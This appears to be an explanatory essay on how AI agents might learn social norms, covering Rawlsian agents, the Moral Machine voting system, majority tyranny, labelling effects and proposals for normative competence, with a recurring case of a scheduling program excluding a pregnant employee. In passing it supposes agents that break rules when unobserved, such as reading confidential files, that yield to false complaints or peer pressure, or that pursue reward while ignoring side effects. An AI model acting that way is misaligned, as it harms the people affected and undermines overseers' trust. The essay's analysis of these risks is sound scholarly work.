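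Another approach is to change the agents' objectives. *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri, 2024) introduces agents called RAWL·E, which balance their own goals against maximin as they learn. Maximin, a principle associated with the philosopher John Rawls, ranks options by how well off they leave the worst-off person. If one way of sharing food gives three agents 10, 10 and 1, and another gives them 6, 6 and 5, the second ranks higher under maximin, although its total is lower.

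In simulated harvesting, the worst-off fared better under the norms that emerged among RAWL·E agents than under those of otherwise similar agents without the principle. The RAWL·E societies were also fairer and had higher overall welfare, though the example with three agents shows that fairness can sometimes reduce overall welfare. The agents also need information about how well off everyone is. A scheduling program with access only to calendars might detect that one colleague always gets the 7 a.m. calls, but not that this colleague has a child to take to school.

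## Do human decisions tell an agent what it ought to do?

The RAWL·E agents pursued fairness because their designers gave them a principle of fairness. An agent that learns only from human decisions would have to find such a principle in records of those decisions. The records might reveal what people do, what they punish, what they say is right, or what they would endorse on reflection, and what the agent finds depends on which of these it looks for. All four usually agree for a convention such as joining meetings at five past, but they can differ for other norms.

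### Learning a norm correctly and acting wrongly

Suppose staff in the London office leave pregnant colleagues off the invitations to important client meetings and think this is considerate. Marta once invited a pregnant colleague anyway, and two people told her to let the woman rest. The scheduling program learns the norm from a year of records of these invitations and objections, and can predict almost perfectly whom the staff would invite and when they would object. Later, Ana is pregnant when her largest client is due to visit London. The program leaves her off the invitation, a colleague takes over the account, and Ana loses her bonus.

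The program has learned the norm without error, and nobody in the office sanctions it. It has still wronged Ana, who wanted to attend and whom nobody asked. Whether it could have done better depends on its target:

| Target | Evidence in the office | What it suggests for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| What people do | Pregnant staff seldom appear in major client meetings | Leave her out |
| What people punish | Two colleagues objected when Marta invited someone | Leave her out |
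| What people say is right | In a survey, most staff call the practice kind | Leave her out |
| What people would endorse on reflection | After hearing that two women lost accounts this way, most staff say each woman should decide | Ask her |

The last row is the hardest to fill, because it describes a discussion that the staff have not had.

The first and third rows are not independent evidence either. Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024) told people how common various behaviours were. People rated a behaviour as more moral after learning that it was common and, by a smaller amount, as less moral after learning that it was uncommon. The shift was larger for fairness and conventions than for behaviour that harms someone. A survey of what people think is right therefore partly measures what they believe others do. If programs act on the survey and make a practice more common, the next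 survey may show more approval of it.

David Hume complained in the eighteenth century that writers on morality pass from what is the case to what ought to be without explaining the step. LessWrong's *descriptive versus normative propositions* illustrates the gap with an apple pie. If Alice has 60% of the pie and Bob has 40%, nothing follows about how they should divide it. To get from its records to a decision about Ana, the program needs an extra premise:

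1. People in this office leave pregnant colleagues off invitations to client meetings.
2. The program ought to do what people in this office do.
3. Therefore, the program ought to leave Ana off the invitation.

Records can support the first statement, but no number of records can establish the second, so the designer has to supply it, knowingly or not. The second statement is harmless for the five-past start, because the others' arrival at that time makes it a good time to arrive, but it is false in Ana's case. A designer could replace "do" with "punish", "say is right" or "would endorse on reflection", but each version needs its own defence. The last is the easiest to defend, and some philosophers think that being right consists in being what people would endorse under suitable conditions. However, the office has no records of what people would endorse on reflection.

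### A vote among models of 1.3 million people

The most ambitious attempt to build a machine's ethics from people's stated judgments used Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. In each of 13 dilemmas, the visitor chooses which of two groups the car will kill. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, start from the problem that ethicists have not agreed on principles that a programmer could write down. They propose to use society's preferences instead, in four steps:

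1. **Collect choices.** The data contain 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each.
2. **Model each person.** The computer describes each outcome by 23 features, such as whether the people are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, and how many of them are children, doctors or athletes. It then estimates how much weight the person gives to each feature.
3. **Summarise.** It averages the weights over all 1.3 million people.
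4. **Choose.** In an emergency, the car scores the available outcomes with the average weights and picks the one with the highest score.

If β is a person's list of weights, the model predicts that this person will choose outcome *x* over outcome *z* with probability

P(*x* over *z*) = Φ(β · (*x* − *z*))

where β · (*x* − *z*) is the difference between the two scores and Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns it into a probability. Suppose someone gives 0.5 points for each person saved and 0.8 points if those people were crossing legally. Saving two pedestrians who were crossing legally scores 1.8, and saving three passengers scores 1.5. The difference is 0.3, so the model predicts that this person will save the pedestrians 62% of the time.

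The car picks the outcome with the highest score without counting votes, despite the paper's title. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that this outcome would win or tie under any of the common voting rules, if the rule were applied to the preferences that the average weights imply. Skipping the vote saves time when the car has a fraction of a second to act. It also means that the averaging in step 3 determines which outcome the car chooses.

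To measure how much averaging distorts the result, the researchers compared the averaged model's choices with a vote among the individual models on 3,000 test dilemmas. The two agreed 98.2% of the time when there were two options and 95.1% when there were ten. This comparison does not test whether the individual models match the people they represent. In a separate simulation with invented voters, the models picked the right winner 84.3% of the time when based on 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4% when based on 100. Real visitors had supplied only about 14 comparisons each. Noothigattu and colleagues point to a later project with a Pittsburgh food charity, in which a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees judged who should receive donations. Many answered up to 100 questions, and the resulting models predicted their choices with about 90% accuracy.

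Unlike the food charity's voters, who knew the problem and had a stake in it, Moral Machine's voters were people who came across a website and chose to play. Nobody selected them to represent a country, let alone everyone such a car might hit. They chose between outcomes in which deaths were certain, so the data leave out the probabilities and degrees of harm that a real driver faces. Their choices may also differ from what they would do at the wheel or say after a long discussion. Of the four targets, the system therefore captures only what people say is right, probably when answering quickly.

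Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that visitors may have been poorly informed or hasty, but expect many of the resulting errors to cancel out. That happens only if the errors point in different directions. If most visitors gave slightly too much weight to an athlete's life, the average would too, however many people took part. The researchers also ask whether gender and profession should count at all. This can't be decided by voting, because someone has to choose the features before anyone votes.

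By design, the system applies only when the car has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law does not determine what to do.

### What averaging does to minorities

*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) examines what happens to a minority when a system averages preferences in this way. The paper's model has two groups, and everyone within a group has the same weights. Each group's weights define an arrow, and the angle between the two arrows measures how much the groups disagree. At 90°, the groups disagree on half of all pairs of outcomes.

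If the minority is a share α of the population and the angle is δ, the average lies at an angle φ from the majority's arrow, where

tan φ = α sin δ / (1 − α + α cos δ)

and the minority gets its way in a share φ/δ of the disputes. For a minority of 30%, this gives:

| Angle between the groups | Choices on which they disagree | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 30% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
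| 150° | 83% | 13% |
| 170° | 94% | 4% |

The minority gets less as the groups disagree more. When their arrows point in nearly opposite directions, part of the majority's weights cancels most of the minority's, and the remainder points in the majority's direction.

All of this assumes that people answer honestly. If they can misreport their preferences, the majority can exaggerate until the average matches what it wants. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever the two groups reach a stable outcome, the majority wins every dispute. With a 30% minority, such an outcome exists unless the groups are more than about 155° apart. Visitors to Moral Machine had little reason to exaggerate because their answers didn't control any cars, but they would have a reason if regulators adopted the system.

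Other ways of combining preferences also have faults. Taking the median of each weight removes an individual's incentive to lie, but in this model the majority then wins every dispute, even if everyone is honest. If one person is picked at random and that person's weights are used, a 30% minority wins 30% of the disputes and nobody has a reason to lie, but few people would want a lottery to decide whom a car should kill. Feffer and colleagues doubt that any formula can reconcile conflicting values by itself, and recommend that people also debate those values. Debate is also a way to get closer to the fourth target.

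*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) reuses the Moral Machine data and treats each of 137 countries as one voter with a single set of weights. This keeps countries with many participants from outweighing the others, but the vote doesn't reflect minority views within a country.

### Judging facts and judging violations

What we learn from asking people about a norm depends on which question we ask. A company that wants a program to enforce a dress code could ask people whether each outfit breaks the code. It could instead ask whether a skirt is short, which sounds more objective, and have the program apply the rule. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the two methods give the same results.

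The researchers invented four codes, for office clothing, school meals, dogs in an apartment building, and comments in an online forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code, the researchers collected 2,000 images or short texts. Twenty people said whether each of the three features was present in an item, without seeing the code. Another 20 read the code and said whether the item violated it. If a participant in the first group saw any of the prohibited features, the researchers counted that participant's answer as a violation.

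The share of people whose answers implied a violation differed between the groups by about 10 percentage points for clothing and comments and 20 for meals and dogs, although logically the results should match. Answers from people who judged the facts usually implied more violations than answers from people who judged the rule. The two groups gave significantly different labels to 37.8% of the meal images, and to 63% of the meal images that people already disagreed about. Telling the people who judged the facts what the judgment was for, such as whether clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting", did not remove the difference.

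A small difference in how many people say yes to each question can reverse a decision. If 12 of 20 people say that a dog is large but only 9 say that it breaks the rule against large dogs, a program that follows the majority will evict the dog when it uses the answers about size, but not when it uses the answers about the rule.

The researchers then trained models on each kind of label and tested how well they predicted people's judgments of violations. Models trained on factual labels were less accurate and wrongly flagged more items as violations. Using factual labels hurt performance as much as adding random errors to 20% to 40% of the training labels, or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. For forum comments, switching to judgment labels raised accuracy by 5.5%, while switching to a larger model raised it by 2.1%. However, results for comments varied a good deal between training runs.

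Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong answer could harm someone. They did not test this explanation, and their participants all came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. They also don't say which procedure is the right way to judge. Still, a program that has to predict how a group classifies behaviour should learn from people's judgments about whether a rule was broken. If the London program learned only the fact "takes place on Friday afternoon", it would flag a meeting from 11:45 to 12:15, which most of the staff would probably allow.

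But better labels would not have helped Ana. If the staff had labelled invitations as acceptable or unacceptable, the program would only have reproduced their norm more accurately.

### The argument for normative competence

Developers could try to prevent such mistakes by building good values or rules into an agent. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue that this cannot be enough. They start from the premise that no instructions cover every situation. Employment contracts don't either, but people fill the gaps using the norms and laws around them. *Alignment is social*, a talk by Hadfield (2025), gives the example of a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. If a vase later appears in its path, the robot knocks it over, because its reward doesn't depend on the vase. A human worker paid on the same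 terms would imagine what the employer and everyone else would think, and walk around it.

Norms have gaps too, and they change. The norm on wearing a mask in a shop, for example, was different in 2019, 2020 and 2023. Communities therefore have institutions, such as courts, that settle what a rule means in a new case, as Hadfield and Weingast describe. On this view, an agent with a fixed copy of the rules misses whatever these institutions decide after the copy is made.

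The essay discusses what an agent should do if it chooses suppliers for a large retailer. A local official urges it to drop a supplier who opposed the official's re-election. In a variant, the supplier has instead used unfair labour practices. Another supplier that is late with its deliveries offers to lower its price, make a false report to a regulator about one of the retailer's competitors, or send money to the agent's own crypto wallet. A principle such as "respect democracy" doesn't settle all of these cases, and communities could reasonably differ on some of them.

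The Knight First Amendment Institute essay therefore proposes agents with two properties. The first is normative competence, which it makes precise by comparing a newcomer with an agent that already knows the community's rules and how members enforce them. A newcomer is competent to within ε if, on average over many communities,

(payoff of the informed agent) − (payoff of the newcomer) ≤ ε

where payoffs include the costs of sanctions. How small ε can be depends on the communities. If a newcomer can learn a rule only by breaking it, even the best learner will do worse than an insider.

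The second property is normative compliance, which is needed because a competent agent might still break rules whenever nobody is looking. The essay measures compliance by sanction regret, the number of punishable acts an agent commits beyond those a norm-following member would commit, giving later acts less weight. In the earlier example, a program reads a competitor's confidential files in an office that catches one offender in 50. If it reads the files 50 times, it can expect one penalty and may still gain more than it loses. Its sanction regret, before any discount for time, is 50.

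Agents would also need institutions they can consult quickly. The essay proposes that bodies of citizens, experts or jurors, chosen democratically and not by AI developers, write down standards and judge example cases. An agent in doubt could ask such a body for a ruling, or for a prediction of how a jury would rule. A retailers' association, for example, might settle the case of the official's request in advance by having its members commit their agents to ignore political pressure.

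### Appropriateness instead of reward

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, by Joel Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, reaches a similar view of norms from a different account of the mind. Hadfield and Weingast's agents weigh payoffs, but in this theory people mostly act by completing a pattern, much as a language model continues a text. In effect, they ask themselves what someone like them would do in such a situation. The theory needs no built-in reward, and it treats careful calculation of consequences as another custom, which economists and engineers learn and enforce among themselves.

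The paper cites as evidence a study of bow makers among the Hadza, who get most of their meat by hunting with bows. Expert makers did not know some of the trade-offs in their own designs, and most participants explained their choices by citing custom or the elders' instructions. The paper also claims that its theory is simpler than its rivals because it uses one mechanism instead of two. This is debatable, because that one mechanism includes everything a person or model has absorbed from a whole culture.

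The theory distinguishes explicit norms, which people can put into words, from implicit ones, which they can't. In a language model, an explicit norm might be an instruction in the prompt, while implicit norms are in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. When the two conflict, the theory predicts that behavior will follow the implicit one. A model trained only on text from 1950 would learn that period's norms about women and authority. If the theory is right, telling such a model to treat Ana as an equal would do little to change how it treats her.

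It also makes the fourth target harder to reach. In this theory, standards for a good argument are also norms, so what people endorse on reflection depends on how their community has taught them to reflect. More thinking can even make things worse. In experiments the paper describes, people read data on whether a gun ban reduced crime, and those who were good with numbers were sometimes better at explaining away a result that went against their politics. Asking a model to reason at length about Ana might likewise produce a more elaborate defence of leaving her out.

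Behaviour can be appropriate under this theory without being right. The theory describes how norms work and explicitly allows for norms that are unfair or inefficient. An earlier paper on the same approach, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), has a section on "pathological appropriateness".

### When the community is wrong

Ana's case is an objection to normative competence as well as to simple imitation. A competent agent and a compliant one would both have left her out. Doing so would incur zero sanction regret, because that measure counts only what the community would classify as punishable, and the office does not classify the omission as an offence. The essay compares its ideal agent to Adam Smith's moral person, who imagines an impartial spectator and tries not to deserve blame, even where nobody would give it. But Smith's spectator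 might blame the whole office for leaving Ana out, and sanction regret would not reflect that blame.

Simulated groups can also settle on rules that every member follows but that leave a minority with almost nothing. An agent that joined such a group and learned its rules would help keep them in force. The essay also proposes that agents help punish violations, for example by refusing to deal with firms that flout the law. An agent that had learned an unjust norm would then penalise people like Marta, who break it for good reason.

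Hadfield conceded in the talk that terrible communities and values exist, but said "that's the human problem". Hadfield thinks it would be undemocratic for researchers to pick the good values themselves, and that the result would not be stable. This is a strong argument against letting a few companies decide what is right for everyone, but it does not show that an agent should go along with a terrible community in the meantime. A human employee who left Ana out could not excuse it by saying that the office's values were for others to fix.

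A better reply is that communities are part of larger ones. The essay notes that American law lets a religious group shun members who dress immodestly, but does not let it abuse children or ignore federal anti-discrimination law. British law likewise forbids employers to treat staff unfavourably because of pregnancy. An agent that could read the norms of the larger communities as well as those of its own corridor would therefore have invited Ana.

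This reply covers many of the worst local norms, but it depends on the wider law being just and on the agent knowing that the law applies. The essay mentions that businesses once had no duty to serve customers of all races. An agent that consulted the law then would have found no rule against turning people away because of their race. The essay also defines a democratic order partly by the equal worth and dignity of all, a fixed principle that the proposal needs in order to distinguish a democratic community from a merely stable one. The two sides therefore disagree more about how much fixed principles can settle than about whether to have them.

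### Manipulating a skilled conformer

An agent that adjusts to disapproval gives power to whoever can produce disapproval. A supplier could flood the retailer's agent with complaints about a rival, and an official could pass off a private grudge as public opinion. An agent that is better at recognizing sanctions may also respond faster to false ones. Language models already give up correct answers when everyone else in a conversation gives the same wrong one.

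The essay's institutions offer some protection. An agent that can ask a recognised body whether a complaint has merit does not have to obey whoever complains loudest. Certificates could prove who is speaking, and reputation records could show how a firm has behaved. These measures work well against strangers with fake accounts but less well against someone who gains control of the institution, since thousands of agents might follow its next ruling at once.

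An audience member at Hadfield's talk raised a slower version of this danger. Institutions have so far needed people to run them, and people can refuse. If agents do more of the work, institutions could drift away from what people want, or whoever controls the most agents could gain power over those institutions. Hadfield answered that agents can follow human institutions without voting or sitting on juries, and proposed juries of ordinary citizens as a check. But Hadfield also expected that agents which run businesses may come to hold legal rights, and said that corporations, which already have them, may be leading society "off of a bit of a cliff". Hadfield's answer does not remove the worry, because an agent trained to comply may carry out an outrageous ruling that a human official or employee could refuse.

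### Principles that people can inspect

Written principles have an advantage over learned norms because people can read them before an agent acts, argue about them, and check afterwards whether the agent followed them. Ana's exclusion is unreadable in a neural network's weights but would be obvious in a list of rules.

Hadfield objects that a constitution means little without institutions to interpret it, since someone has to decide how phrases such as "due process" apply to each case. Hadfield also objects that the rules behind commercial models are secret. A developer can end the secrecy by publishing its rules, and Anthropic had published a constitution for its model Claude in 2023. The objection about interpretation is harder to answer, but a vague principle can still rule out clear cases such as Ana's, even if it leaves others open.

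The Knight First Amendment Institute proposal would itself produce written standards that people can inspect, along with rulings on hard cases. It adds a public process for revising them. Such bodies do not yet exist for agents to consult, and the NormGym results suggest that current models are far from competent without them.

Some designs already combine learned norms with a fixed test. In *PAVE* (2026), a language-model agent separately estimates how strongly others believe people should follow a rule, such as stopping at a red light, and how much it would gain by breaking it. It then judges whether the situation justifies a violation. One requirement is necessity: compliance would cause real harm, such as injury or a failed emergency response. Convenience and peer pressure do not count. People can read and dispute this test, but it suits emergencies better than injustice. Leaving Ana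 out causes no physical injury, so *PAVE* would probably not let the program break the office's norm for her.

A designer could instead put a short list of prohibitions ahead of anything the program learns, much as Noothigattu and colleagues put the law ahead of the vote. With a ban on excluding people because of pregnancy, the program would invite Ana and let her decide whether to come. It would still learn from the staff when meetings start and which afternoons to avoid. According to the essay, agents should also tell the people they work for about the likely downsides of a choice, so the program could warn Ana's manager that two colleagues may object. The list would protect only the people its designer had thought of. A colleague the office leaves out for some other bad reason would have to rely on someone noticing and complaining.
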